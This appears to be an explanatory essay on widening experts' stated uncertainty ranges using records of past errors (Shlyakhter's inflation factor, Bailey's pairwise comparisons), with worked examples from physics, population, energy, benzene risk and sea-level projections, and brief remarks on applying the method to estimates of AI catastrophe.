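# Widening stated uncertainty ranges by the record of past surprises, and what this does to estimates of AI catastrophe

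## What a stated range promises and how past surprises can correct it

Experts who estimate an uncertain quantity, such as the mass of a particle or a country's population in twenty years, often add a range that they expect to contain the true value. In many fields, researchers later compared such ranges with the true values and found that the values fell outside far more often than the experts had allowed for. Several statistical methods, developed in particle physics and risk analysis, use the size of those past misses to widen new ranges. These methods are harder to apply to estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a disaster of similar scale caused by artificial intelligence, because nobody can yet compare those estimates with an outcome.

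### Coverage

A stated range is an interval together with the probability that it contains the truth. A forecaster who gives 40 to 50 million as a 90% range for a country's population in 2050 accepts a one-in-ten chance that the population will fall outside it. An outcome outside the range is a surprise. One surprise proves little, since the forecaster allowed for some, and one success proves even less. An outsider can check coverage, the share of stated ranges that contained the truth. For a large set of 90% ranges, coverage should be near 90%.

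If a forecaster's 90% ranges are exactly right and cover unrelated matters, the rate of surprises should be close to 10%, but how close depends on the number of ranges. With 20 ranges, there will be two surprises on average, but luck alone will produce four or more about 13% of the time, so four surprises are weak evidence of overconfidence. With 200 ranges, luck alone would produce that rate of surprises or higher (40 or more) less than once in 10,000 tries.

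The probability the expert attached to the range also matters. Anders Sandberg's blog post *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* discusses graphs of particle constants over time, in which several later values lie outside the original error bars. The bars are 68% ranges, which should miss about one time in three, so these misses alone don't show that the physicists were overconfident.

### The normal curve and the normalised error

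Coverage counts misses without measuring their size. To compare a miss on a particle's mass with a miss on a population, an analyst needs a common unit, usually the standard deviation. This measures how widely values scatter around their average (the square root of the mean squared distance from it). If errors follow the normal curve, a symmetric bell shape, then 68% of true values lie within one standard deviation of the estimate, 90% within 1.645, 95% within 1.96 and 98% within about 2.33. Dividing the half-width of a 90% range by 1.645 therefore gives the standard deviation the range implies, if its author assumed a normal curve.

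The central limit theorem justifies using the normal curve for the average of many independent random errors. But *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) points out that the theorem no longer applies when most of the uncertainty comes from systematic errors, such as a badly calibrated instrument. Researchers mostly still assume the normal curve in such cases.

The normalised error, x, is the distance between the true value a and the estimate A, divided by the stated standard deviation Δ:

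x = (a − A) / Δ

Shlyakhter worked the sum for the electron. In 1961 the recommended value of its mass was 0.510976 ± 0.000007 MeV (an energy unit that particle physicists also use for mass). The figure after the ± is one standard deviation, a convention that Robinson and Zyla (2025), in *Physical Constants*, still follow in the current official table. By 1990 the recommended value was 0.51099906, with an uncertainty some 47 times smaller, so it can stand in for the truth:

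x = (0.51099906 − 0.510976) / 0.000007 ≈ 3.3

Under the normal curve, a miss at least that large in either direction has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The implied 95% range for 1961 ran from 0.510962 to 0.510990, and the later value lies above it. The estimate was very accurate, off by less than 0.005%, but its stated uncertainty was too small. An inflation factor of 1.7, meaning a half-width 1.7 times as large, would have brought the true value just inside the 95% range. Nobody in 1961 could have worked out that factor from the electron alone. They would have needed an error record, meaning a collection of older estimates, with their ranges, whose true values had since become known.

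### Where the idea came from

Bukhvostov (1973), at the nuclear physics institute in Leningrad, made one of the first such records in *On the Statistical Meaning of Experimental Data*. It compared 209 results from a 1964 table of particle properties with the far more accurate values of 1972. Nine results missed the 1972 value by more than three standard deviations, where the normal curve predicts fewer than one on average. Bukhvostov repeated the exercise in 1997 with 933 results from a 1978 table. *On the probability distribution of the experimental results* reports 65 misses of that size, where two or three would be expected.

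The best-known study is Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002), first published in 1986. It examined how often newer measurements of quantities such as the speed of light fell outside the error bars of older ones. Its surprise index is the share of new results lying more than 2.3 old standard deviations from the old result, which puts them outside a 98% range. The index should therefore be 2%. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, it was between about 10% and 40%, even though careful people were measuring quantities that don't change.

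Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was wrong by 0.6%, three times its stated standard deviation. He had relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air, and the error went unnoticed for 15 years. Six measurements made before 1973 of a number that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well, but the more accurate ones that followed differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Henrion and Fischhoff knew of no explanation in the experimental procedure. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* recounts that measured values of the speed of light dipped so far in the 1930s and 1940s, relative to their error bars, that some physicists proposed that the speed itself might be changing.

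The one exception was a set of experiments comparing the absolute ohm with the ohm kept at the US National Bureau of Standards. The experimenters knew that the ratio should be one, and their results clustered around one too tightly for the error bars they gave. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 200 and concludes that the experimenters had somehow steered towards the right answer. So a record of past errors can also make experimenters look too accurate, if they knew what result to expect.

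Alexander Shlyakhter, a physicist at Harvard, used the record of past errors to correct new ranges. *Estimating the Range of Uncertainty in Future Development*, his July 1992 paper with Kammen, used this approach to estimate the chance of a catastrophic rise in sea level. By 1994 he had extended the record to population and energy forecasts and set out a procedure for multiplying new ranges. The procedure uses a parameter, u, for how far true standard deviations tend to exceed stated ones.

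### Three faults that call for different repairs

Surprises can be too frequent because the stated ranges are too narrow, because the estimates tend to err in the same direction, or because a few errors are far larger than the rest. A real error record usually contains some of each.

Ranges that are merely too narrow are the simplest to correct. If an expert's errors follow a normal curve but are typically twice as large as the ranges imply, doubling every half-width fully corrects them.

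Widening is a poor remedy for estimates that are biased in one direction. Hammitt and Shlyakhter note that financial analysts, for example, have tended to overestimate the growth of company earnings. If an expert states the scatter correctly but guesses one standard deviation too low on average, reaching 95% coverage by widening alone means increasing the half-width from 1.96 to about 2.65 standard deviations. Much of the added width lies on the side where the true value rarely falls. Moving every estimate up by one standard deviation gives the same coverage without widening, but this requires knowing the direction of the bias. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) explains that systematic errors in a laboratory usually have the same sign from one trial to the next and come to light only gradually, as independent groups compare results.

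Widening every range by the same factor works poorly for very large errors. *Not Normal* (Bailey 2016) describes a comparison of radioactivity measurements in water in which one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31. Covering that miss with a 95% range would take an inflation factor of about 87,000, which would make every other range in the comparison too wide to be useful. The miss looks like a plain mistake, and Shlyakhter cites an estimate that 5 to 10% of the entries in routine scientific data sets are gross errors. But careful work also produces large misses. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant 50 standard deviations from the accepted one, and tracing the cause to a plausible but wrong assumption about one piece of equipment took eight years.

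Bailey compared about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in pairs, plus a small extra set for seven physical constants. The results let readers distinguish ranges that are too narrow from occasional huge errors. The table shows the share of pairs that disagree by more than a given number of standard deviations, after allowing for the stated uncertainty of both measurements.

| | More than 1 | More than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 |
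|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 32% | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 47% | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Physical constants | 42% | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |

The measurements do not look too bad in the first column. For the physical constants, an inflation factor of 1.24 would be enough to turn 32% into the observed 42%. If the stated ranges were simply too narrow, the same factor would put disagreements beyond five standard deviations at about 1 pair in 18,000, but the last column shows 1 in 13. No single multiplier fits both ends of the table. The far end matters more for catastrophes, which are extreme outcomes almost by definition.

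### The rules and what they assume

One kind of rule multiplies the half-width of the stated range by an inflation factor taken from a record of past errors. Another replaces the normal distribution with a heavy-tailed one, under which large errors are much more probable. The most radical kind discards the stated range and builds an empirical prediction interval by placing the distribution of the forecaster's own past errors around the new estimate. This last kind can also correct a tendency to estimate too high or too low, because it uses the direction of past errors as well as their size.

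All of them assume that future errors will resemble past ones. Some evidence supports this. Shlyakhter plotted successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime and found that the errors shrank over the years but the normalised errors did not. Physicists' stated uncertainties had shrunk along with their errors, so they were no better at judging how wrong they might be. A factor drawn from the early measurements would have remained useful for the later ones.

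The assumption is shakier when the record comes from one field and the estimate from another. When researchers ask people, including experts, for 98% ranges on facts that can be looked up, the true value typically falls outside the range 20 to 45% of the time, according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter. Yet weather forecasters' probabilities of rain match the observed frequencies well, and correcting them by the general record would make them worse. Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute the forecasters' skill to practice on many similar events, with rapid feedback. People who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe have neither, which is a reason to expect them to be overconfident but doesn't measure their overconfidence. Shlyakhter conceded that data on past misunderstandings cannot prevent a present misunderstanding of a significantly different situation, and can only help in choosing a safety margin.

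### Log-odds

Ranges for the probability of AI catastrophe are harder to widen, because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 100%. Suppose someone puts the risk at 5%, with a range from 1% to 20%. Doubling the distance from the estimate to the lower end would put that end at minus 3%.

The usual solution is to widen the range on another scale and then convert it back. Shlyakhter did this for risk ratios, which compare the rate of a disease in two groups and can never fall below zero. One study of leukaemia among electricians found a ratio of 3.0, with a lopsided 95% range from 1.3 to 7.0. After taking natural logarithms, the estimate is 1.10 and the range is almost exactly symmetric, from 0.26 to 1.95.

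For probabilities the corresponding scale is log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.20, and 90% has log-odds of +2.20. The log-odds are −4.60 at 1% and −6.91 at 0.1%. Because the scale runs from minus to plus infinity, a range can grow by any factor and still convert back to probabilities between 0 and 100%. The scale also spreads out small probabilities, so the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as long as the step from 50% to 9%.

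Correcting estimates of AI catastrophe this way requires deciding how large the correction should be when no error record for such estimates exists, and whether the corrected range is still useful. A forecaster who always answers "between 0 and 100%" will never be surprised, but that range can't help anyone make a decision. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that expert knowledge can have negative value when it induces unwarranted confidence, and also when it is stated so hesitantly that overstated claims displace it.

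## Building a record of past errors

Every rule for widening a range starts from a record of past errors. Whoever builds that record has to decide what to count as the true value and which embarrassing cases to leave out, among other choices that can double or halve the correction.

### Pairing each old value with a better one

Shlyakhter started from published tables of measurements in nuclear and particle physics, which listed a value, a stated uncertainty and a date for each entry. For each quantity, he paired the earliest entry with the latest, took the later value as the truth and calculated the normalised error x, as in the electron example. He kept only pairs whose old uncertainty was at least four times the new one, so that the new value was probably close to the truth. He also dropped pairs with x of 10 or more, to exclude outright blunders.

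The new value has an error of its own, which makes x slightly too large. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if the new uncertainty is a quarter of the old one, the typical gap between the two values is √(1 + 1/16) ≈ 1.03 times the old uncertainty. Shlyakhter's *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors* therefore puts the bias at about 3%. But if the new uncertainty is a third of what it should be, which the history of these measurements doesn't rule out, the bias is 25%.

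Laboratories rarely measure the same environmental sample twice, but soil samples from around a former uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, were remeasured because lawyers in a dispute over the plant wanted data that would stand up in court. Shlyakhter obtained about 200 pairs of original and repeat measurements, covering three uranium isotopes, and the errors looked much like those in nuclear physics. Among other things, the original analysts had overlooked the uncertainty in how much uranium their chemical procedure extracted. But Shlyakhter divided each difference by the original measurement's uncertainty alone. If the repeats were only as precise as the originals, accurate error bars would still have put 16% of the differences beyond two standard deviations, instead of 5%. The soil record is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than the physics records.

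Forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, but some researchers estimate forecast errors before the outcome is known. Shlyakhter and Kammen (1992), in *Sea-level rise or fall?*, used 69 forecasts of US energy demand in the year 2000. As they explain in their longer paper of the same year, they treated the average of eight forecasts from 1990 as the truth. They measured the stated uncertainty by the scatter among forecasts published at about the same time, rather than by the forecasters' own ranges. They checked whether the small size of the groups, some with only 11 forecasts, could explain the large errors, and found that it could not. But their method compares old opinion with newer opinion. It gave a u of about 1, whereas Shlyakhter's later work on forecasts for 1990, which used actual outcomes and the forecasters' own ranges, gave about 3.

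### Comparing every measurement with every other

Bailey avoided the question of what counts as the truth by comparing all the measurements of a quantity with each other. For two measurements xᵢ and xⱼ with uncertainties uᵢ and uⱼ, the normalised difference is

z = |xᵢ − xⱼ| / √(uᵢ² + uⱼ²)

Suppose three laboratories report 10 ± 1, 12 ± 1 and 20 ± 2. The first two results differ by 2, and their combined uncertainty is 1.41, so z is 1.4. Comparing the third result with the first and second gives z values of 4.5 and 3.6. We can see that something is wrong without knowing the right answer, but the calculation doesn't show which laboratory made the mistake.

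One bad measurement affects every pair that includes it, so the share of pairs that disagree can be larger than the share of measurements that are wrong. If one of ten laboratories is badly wrong and the other nine agree, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, which is 20% of the pairs but only 10% of the measurements. The number of pairs also grows roughly with the square of the number of measurements, so a few frequently measured quantities could dominate the record. Bailey gave each pair among ten measurements a weight of 10/45, which makes a quantity's total weight equal to its number of measurements. Other weightings made little difference to most of the results.

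The method misses any error that all the measurements share. Millikan relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air, and if every laboratory did the same, their results would agree and all be wrong. Bailey found that physics measurements published close together in time agreed better than those published far apart, which suggests shared methods or pressure to match earlier results. Shlyakhter's long gap between the old and new values gives researchers more time to find such errors. Any attempt to judge forecasts of AI catastrophe by how far the forecasters disagree would also miss the errors they share.

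### Turning high and low projections into standard deviations

Unlike a physicist's error bar, a demographer's "low", "medium" and "high" projections usually have no conventional meaning, because they come from running a model several times with different assumptions, for example about growth rates. Kaack (2017) notes that such scenarios are typically not meant to have probabilities attached. To calculate x, the analyst has to assign a probability.

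Shlyakhter assumed that the interval from the low value L to the high value U had a 68% chance of containing the true value T. The standard deviation is then half the interval. With R as the middle or reference value,

x = 2(T − R) / (U − L)

When the reference value R wasn't midway between L and U, he divided by U − R if the outcome was above R and by R − L if it was below. For lower, reference and upper projections of 90, 100 and 130 and an outcome of 85, x is −15/10 = −1.5. Dividing by half the full interval would have given −0.75 and made the miss look ordinary. Bailey treated lopsided error bars the same way. About 13% of the particle physics measurements had them.

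The probability assumed for the ranges has a large effect on x. Reading the same projections as 90% ranges instead of 68% ranges makes the implied standard deviation smaller and every x about 1.65 times as large. For example, Shlyakhter and Kammen (1993), in *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, give an x of −5.3 for the United Nations' 1972 projection of the French population in 1985. This value assumes a 68% range, and the other rows of the table convert it to other assumed probabilities.

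| Assumed probability of the low–high range | Half-width in standard deviations | x for France |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | −3.6 |
| 68% | 1.00 | −5.3 |
| 90% | 1.645 | −8.7 |
| 95% | 1.96 | −10.4 |

France would be excluded in the last row, because Shlyakhter and Kammen left out countries with errors of 10 or more. So a stricter reading of the old ranges makes each error larger, but it also pushes more of the worst errors past that cutoff and out of the record.

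Shlyakhter defended 68% as the cautious choice, since any higher figure would make the forecasters look even more overconfident. That seems right, but the choice would hardly matter if analysts read new ranges in the same way as old ones. If 95% of past outcomes fell within 8 half-widths of the middle projection, a new 95% range has to extend 8 half-widths to each side, whatever probability anyone attached to the original ranges. Shlyakhter and Kammen instead read the UN's old projections as 68% ranges and its current ones as 95% ranges, to allow for the "(hopefully) improved reliability" of recent work. This halves the widening. Shlyakhter's energy data give little reason to expect such an improvement. The forecasts made in 1987 were somewhat more accurate than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so the normalised errors were about the same size.

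### What the records contain

Once every case has an x, the analyst ranks the errors by size, ignoring sign, and plots the share that exceeds each value. With 79 pairs, the largest error is plotted at 1/79, or 1.3%. Shlyakhter used a logarithmic vertical scale, on which the normal curve bends down more and more steeply. An exponential curve is a straight line on that scale, because the share shrinks by the same proportion with each further standard deviation.

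| Record | Cases kept | Stand-in for the truth | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses and lifetimes of elementary particles | 79 | Later, more precise measurement | x below 10 |
| Magnetic moments of atomic nuclei | 185 | Later, more precise measurement | x below 10 |
| Neutron scattering lengths | 76 | Later, more precise measurement | x below 10 |
| Uranium in soil | About 200 | Repeat measurement of the same samples | No stated cut-off |
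| UN population projections for 1985 | 114 or 133 of 164 countries | Census figures | x below 10 |
| US energy projections for 1990 | 400 of 544 | Actual 1990 figures | x up to 100 |

In the physics data sets, 15 to 30% of the errors exceeded two standard deviations, compared with the 5% predicted by a normal distribution. About 5% exceeded four standard deviations, roughly 700 times the predicted share.

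The social forecasts did worse. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that the best-fitting curve for the population and energy errors puts almost half of them beyond two standard deviations. Restricting the population record to 37 industrialised countries, which generally have better statistics, helped only a little. The energy record comes from projections for 1990 in the 1983, 1985 and 1987 editions of the US government's *Annual Energy Outlook*. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) analysed more than 170 sectors that produce or consume energy. It points out that a triangular distribution does even worse than a normal one, because it gives outcomes beyond its end points zero probability.

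### The cases left out

The exclusions in the last column of the table matter a good deal. The three editions supplied 182, 185 and 177 energy projections with usable ranges, and Shlyakhter dropped 47, 50 and 47 of them because x exceeded 100, a total of 144 out of 544, or 26%. A range wide enough to contain 95% of the remaining outcomes would have contained only about 70% of all outcomes. For the population record, the figure is 77% if he kept 133 countries and 66% if he kept 114.

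The alternative, keeping every case, would make the range too wide to use. To cover 95% of the full energy record, it would have to extend more than 100 standard deviations to each side. Many of these enormous values probably come from tiny ranges rather than large misses. If a sector barely responds to the assumptions that the modellers varied, its high and low projections almost coincide. With a half-width of 0.1%, a miss of just over 10% is enough to push x past 100. In some sectors the two projections were identical, so x couldn't be calculated and the case never entered the record.

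Shlyakhter dropped the energy cases on the grounds that errors this large could not come from uncertainty about the model's inputs. Some of the excluded countries had unexpected migration, often of war refugees, and x reached 300. Others had unreliable censuses or governments that misreported figures for political reasons. *Statistics of Past Errors* describes the migration cases as the use of a wrong model.

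The justification is good for the bad censuses, where the supposed truth was itself in doubt. It is poor for the refugees, because a forecaster today may also be using the wrong model and can't remove the case in advance. We can settle most disputes about exclusions by asking whether someone could have applied the rule before the outcome was known. An analyst can leave out countries without a reliable census and then decline to apply the resulting factor to such countries. A cut-off on x depends on the outcome, so an analyst can't use it to identify the new forecasts for which the factor will fail. An analyst who does use one would do better to publish both the factor for the remaining cases and the share of cases excluded.

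Shlyakhter found that moderate changes to the cut-off left the distribution of the remaining errors in physics much the same. The inflation factor is the 95% bound (the value that 95% of the differences stay below) divided by 1.96. How much a cut-off of 10 standard deviations lowers this factor depends on how many errors lie beyond it, and Bailey's larger collection allows a rough calculation. In nuclear physics, 0.9% of the weighted pairs differ by more than 10 standard deviations, and removing them lowers the 95% bound from 4.0 to about 3.6. In comparisons where many laboratories measure the same thing, 4.2% of pairs differ by that much, and removing them lowers the bound from 9.0 to about 6 and the inflation factor from 4.6 to about 3.1. The cut-off affects bounds above 95% more, because a record with no errors over 10 cannot produce a bound over 10.

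The counts of 114 and 133 countries probably differ because the number of countries within the cut-off depends on the probability assigned to the UN ranges. In *Sea-level rise or fall?* Shlyakhter and Kammen treated the UN projections as 50% ranges and kept 133 countries. They later switched to 68%, which makes every x about 1.5 times as large and should push more countries past the cut-off of 10. Shlyakhter kept 114 countries in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, as expected, but his other 1994 paper and the 1993 paper with Kammen combine the 68% reading with the old count of 133. The old count was most likely carried over, though he doesn't say so. The fitted u is about 3 in every version, even though larger errors should have raised it and the loss of 19 countries should have lowered it, so the 3 is best treated as a rough figure.

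Exclusions can also happen before an analyst sees the data. The standard review of particle physics drops some older measurements from its tables, and Bailey went back to earlier editions to recover them. He also kept retracted results, because they were the best available when they appeared. He notes that the earlier studies reporting exponential tails had all left out some measurements. The largest had rejected the 20% of its data that disagreed most.

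### How many independent cases a record holds

A 95% bound depends on the largest 5% of errors, so even a fairly long record has few cases that bear on it directly. If the cases are independent, the chance that all n errors fall within the true bound is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% only when n reaches 59. With fewer cases, the largest error in the record isn't a safe upper limit for the bound, because there is more than a 5% chance that the true bound is larger.

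Shlyakhter's 79 particle pairs pass this test but don't fix the bound precisely. On average, four errors in a record of that length will lie beyond the true bound, but the number could easily be anywhere from one to eight by chance. The bound could therefore be anywhere between the ninth-largest error and the largest. For errors distributed like those in his physics sets, this typically means between 3 and 6 standard deviations, or an inflation factor between 1.5 and 3. Pooling the three physics sets gives 340 pairs and a much narrower interval, if all three share the same pattern of overconfidence.

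The 400 energy cases look better still, but they are not 400 separate tests, because they all concern the US economy in 1990 and many sectors appear in all three editions. Shlyakhter argued that the projections were generally independent because the errors were roughly symmetric around zero and had no strong trends. Symmetry isn't enough to establish independence, because a single surprise can produce errors in both directions. If oil turns out cheaper than the modellers assumed, for example, oil consumption will be higher than projected and consumption of competing fuels will be lower.

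One of his own findings also suggests that the errors were not independent. He expected projections to be more reliable for aggregated sectors of the economy than for individual ones, but they were not. Independent errors would have partly cancelled in the totals, while the ranges would have cancelled much less, because a low-growth scenario lowers most sectors at once. Normalised errors should then have been smaller for the totals.

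A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that a dependent record is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two cases, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Nobody has measured ρ for these data, but as an illustration, 400 cases with a correlation of only 0.05 have an effective number of 19. That is far below 59, so the record could not set a 95% bound without further assumptions. The population record has the same problem, because if UN demographers misjudged how fast birth rates were falling, the mistake would have affected dozens of countries.

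Bailey dealt with dependence by resampling. To find out how uncertain his distributions were, he drew quantities at random, each with all its measurements, until he had as many as in the original set, and repeated this 1,000 times. Drawing individual measurements instead gave uncertainties too small to match the scatter visible in the data. The equivalent for forecasts would be to draw whole target years. Shlyakhter's energy record has only one target year, 1990, but researchers who later tested US energy forecasts had more.

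Fitting a curve to the whole record makes better use of a small sample, because the many moderate errors then help to determine the 95% bound. But the bound then depends on the shape of the curve. Shlyakhter formally tested the exponential shape on his physics data, and the test rejected it unless he left out errors of four standard deviations or more, which is about where the 95% bound for those data lies.

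## Deriving and applying Shlyakhter's inflation factor

Shlyakhter derived the shape of his curve by assuming that experts estimate a quantity without bias but underestimate their standard deviation, some slightly and some badly. Bukhvostov had made much the same argument in 1973.

### Why the tails are long

Let t be the true standard deviation divided by the stated one. If t is 1, the expert judged the uncertainty correctly, and if t is 3, the errors are typically three times as large as the stated range implies. Nobody knows t for a new estimate, so the rule averages over the possible values of t.

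Suppose that t is 1 for half of a group of estimates and 3 for the other half. Errors of more than four stated standard deviations almost never occur in the first half but occur 18% of the time in the second, so they occur about 9% of the time overall. A normal curve with the same overall standard deviation gives a similar 7.4%. Beyond eight stated standard deviations, however, the two halves together give 0.38% and the normal curve only 0.035%. Averaging normal curves of different widths makes extreme errors much more common than a single normal curve with the same standard deviation would.

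Shlyakhter let t take any value above 1, with a probability density shaped like the right-hand half of a normal curve:

f(t) = √(2/π) · (1/u) · exp(−(t − 1)² / (2u²)) for t > 1, and 0 otherwise

The density is highest at t = 1, and a larger u spreads it toward higher values of t. With u = 1, the median of t is 1.7, and about a third of estimates have a true standard deviation more than twice the stated one. With u = 3, the median is 3.0 and a third of the values exceed 4. As u approaches 0, every t approaches 1 and the distribution of errors approaches the normal curve.

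For a given t, the chance of an error larger than x stated standard deviations, in either direction, is erfc(x/(t√2)). Here erfc is the complementary error function, which gives the area in the tails of a normal curve. Averaging over t gives the share of all errors larger than x:

S(x) = √(2/π) · (1/u) · ∫₁^∞ exp(−(t − 1)² / (2u²)) · erfc(x / (t√2)) dt

The integral has no simple solution, but we can approximate its behaviour for large x. There the expression inside it is roughly proportional to exp(−x²/(2t²) − t²/(2u²)). As t increases, x²/(2t²) shrinks and t²/(2u²) grows. Their sum is smallest at t² = ux, where each equals x/(2u), so S(x) falls roughly as exp(−x/u). The normal curve falls much faster, roughly as exp(−x²/2). As x increases from five to ten standard deviations, the share of errors larger than x drops by a factor of about 85 on the curve for u = 1, and by a factor of about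 40 million billion on the normal curve.

For quick estimates, Shlyakhter gives an approximation that holds when u is at least 1 and x is at least 3:

S(x) ≈ exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

For values of u from 1 to 4, the approximation is within about 6% of the integral at the 90% and 95% bounds, but it can be off by a quarter at the 99% bound.

### The inflation factors

The bound of a 95% range is the x at which S(x) is 5%, and dividing this bound by 1.96 gives the inflation factor. The table gives the results of evaluating the integral numerically.

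| u | 95% bound, in stated standard deviations | Factor for a 90% range | Factor for a 95% range | Factor for a 99% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.85 | 1.86 | 1.97 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 5.98 | 2.80 | 3.05 | 3.58 |
| 3 | 8.14 | 3.75 | 4.15 | 4.97 |
| 4 | 10.31 | 4.72 | 5.26 | 6.37 |

Shlyakhter and Kammen published slightly lower factors for 95% ranges (1.9, 3.0, 4.1 and 5.2), which they read off a graph. The difference is too small to matter.

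The factor rises with the confidence level, so the same u gives different multipliers at different levels. At 95%, the shape of the tails still has little effect. With u = 1, the overall standard deviation of the errors is 1.9 times the stated one, and a normal curve widened by that amount would give nearly the same 95% range as Shlyakhter's curve. The difference is larger further out, where Shlyakhter's curve places 1.8% of errors beyond five stated standard deviations, compared with 0.8% for the widened normal curve.

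### Estimating u and widening a range

Shlyakhter proposed a procedure in three steps:

1. Build an error record and plot the share of errors larger than each value of x.
2. Compare the plot with the curves for different values of u and choose the closest.
3. Use that u to widen the new range.

The approximation can replace the graph in the second step. In Shlyakhter's physics data, S(4) was about 0.05. Solving for u gives (4/ln 20 − 0.6)/0.7 ≈ 1.05, which is close to his fit of about 1 for laboratory and environmental measurements. His fit for population and energy projections was about 3.

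A short record leaves u uncertain. For the 79 particle pairs, the range of possible 95% bounds puts u between 0.6 and 2, and a u of 2 requires 1.5 times as much widening as a u of 1.

The third step stretches the two sides of the range separately. If L, R and U are the lower, reference and upper values and Z is the inflation factor, the new limits are:

new lower limit = R − Z(R − L)

new upper limit = R + Z(U − R)

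Shlyakhter and Kammen applied this to a United Nations projection of the French population in 2005. The lower, reference and upper values were about 58.0, 58.9 and 59.7 million. They treated these as a 95% range and multiplied the distance from the reference value to each limit by 4.1, which gave a range of 55.2 to 62.1 million. The actual figure was about 61 million, outside the UN's range but inside the wider one. If they had read the UN's range as a 68% range, like its older ones, the new limits would have been about 52 and 65 million.

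Shlyakhter admitted that "real life is not quite that simple", because the available records are usually only partly relevant. He advised taking u from the record that most resembles the estimate in question. He also suggested sorting scientific models into a few groups by past reliability, so that an analyst without a record could use a default value.

### Cancer risk from benzene in soil

Shlyakhter's main worked example concerns children who swallow soil containing benzene, which can cause cancer. The model multiplies the benzene concentration, the amount of soil swallowed and benzene's potency as a carcinogen, then divides by body weight. It assumes exposure on one day a week, for 20 weeks a year, over ten years.

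Each of the three multiplied quantities has a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a normal curve. The logarithms have standard deviations of 0.77, 0.80 and 0.67. Treating the errors as independent gives the logarithm of the risk a standard deviation of about 1.30. The median lifetime risk is 1.6 in 10 billion.

With the stated uncertainties, the 95th percentile of the logarithm is 1.645 × 1.30 ≈ 2.1 above the median, so the 95th percentile of the risk itself is about 8 times the median. A small allowance for differences in body weight brings it to about 1.4 in a billion.

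To include unsuspected errors, Shlyakhter ran 1,000 simulated trials for each of several values of u. Each trial drew t from the half-normal curve and then drew an error from a normal curve with standard deviation t. The 95th percentile is the upper end of a 90% range, so the 90% column of the table applies. With u = 1, the distance from the median grows to 3.06 × 1.30 ≈ 4.0. The multiplier becomes about 53 and the risk about 8.5 in a billion, six times the original figure. With u = 3, the risk would be about 1 in 2 million, more than 300 times the original.

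An inflation factor that looks modest can have a very large effect when the uncertainty is on a logarithmic scale, because it multiplies the exponent. The effect on the risk depends on how wide the original range was.

Some risk assessors guard against error by setting every input to a pessimistic value. Multiplying the three upper 95th percentiles and dividing by a low body weight gives 8.8 in a billion, almost the same as the rule with u = 1. Shlyakhter calls the agreement coincidental. It arises because the pessimistic method adds the three standard deviations instead of taking the root of their summed squares. When the three are similar in size, this widens the range by a factor of about √3, or 1.7. The method would not widen the range with one uncertain input, and would widen it by a factor of more than 3 with ten.

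### A sea-level rise of 150 cm

The best-known application concerns extreme sea-level rise. *A projection of future sea level* (Oerlemans, 1989) estimated a most likely rise of 33 cm by 2050, with a standard deviation of 32 cm. Shlyakhter asked how likely a rise of more than 150 cm would be. The normal curve gave a probability of about 5 in a million, while u = 1 gave 1.8%, some 3,400 times greater. He argued that policy should rest on the 1.8% figure.

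The first number doesn't follow from the printed projection. A rise of 150 cm is (150 − 33)/32 ≈ 3.7 standard deviations above the estimate, and a normal distribution gives a probability of about 1 in 8,000 for an upward error at least that large. That is about 24 times the published probability.

The explanation is in a graph caption in Shlyakhter and Kammen's 1992 discussion paper, repeated in their 1993 paper. They fitted their own curve to Oerlemans's calculation and got 33 ± 26 cm, so 150 cm was 4.5 standard deviations above their central estimate. The table compares the results, with S(x) halved because only a rise counts.

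| | Distance to 150 cm | Normal curve | u = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed projection, 33 ± 32 cm | 3.7 | 1 in 8,000 | 3.0% | About 230 |
| Fitted curve, 33 ± 26 cm | 4.5 | 3.4 in a million | 1.4% | About 4,200 |
| Published result | Not given | About 5 in a million | 1.8% | 3,400 |

The fitted curve nearly reproduces the published figures, and rounding could explain much of the remaining difference. With a standard deviation of 26.5 cm, the normal curve gives a probability of 5 in a million and the rule gives 1.5%. *Sea-level rise or fall?* gives a 0.5% probability of a rise above one metre, which also requires a standard deviation of about 26 cm. Neither caption explains why the fit was narrower than Oerlemans's own figure, which he said included uncertainty about future temperatures.

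The mismatch hardly affects Shlyakhter's conclusion that such a rise was a realistic possibility. Changing the standard deviation from 26 to 32 cm roughly doubles the probability under his rule but multiplies the probability under the normal curve by nearly 40. The ratio of 3,400 therefore reflects how quickly the normal curve falls more than it reflects sea level.

The choice of u matters more. No history of sea-level projections existed, so Shlyakhter used the value for physical measurements and called it a lower estimate. But sea level also depends on population growth and energy use, for which he had found a u of about 3. That value would raise the probability from 1.4% to about 9%.

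### What the rule takes for granted

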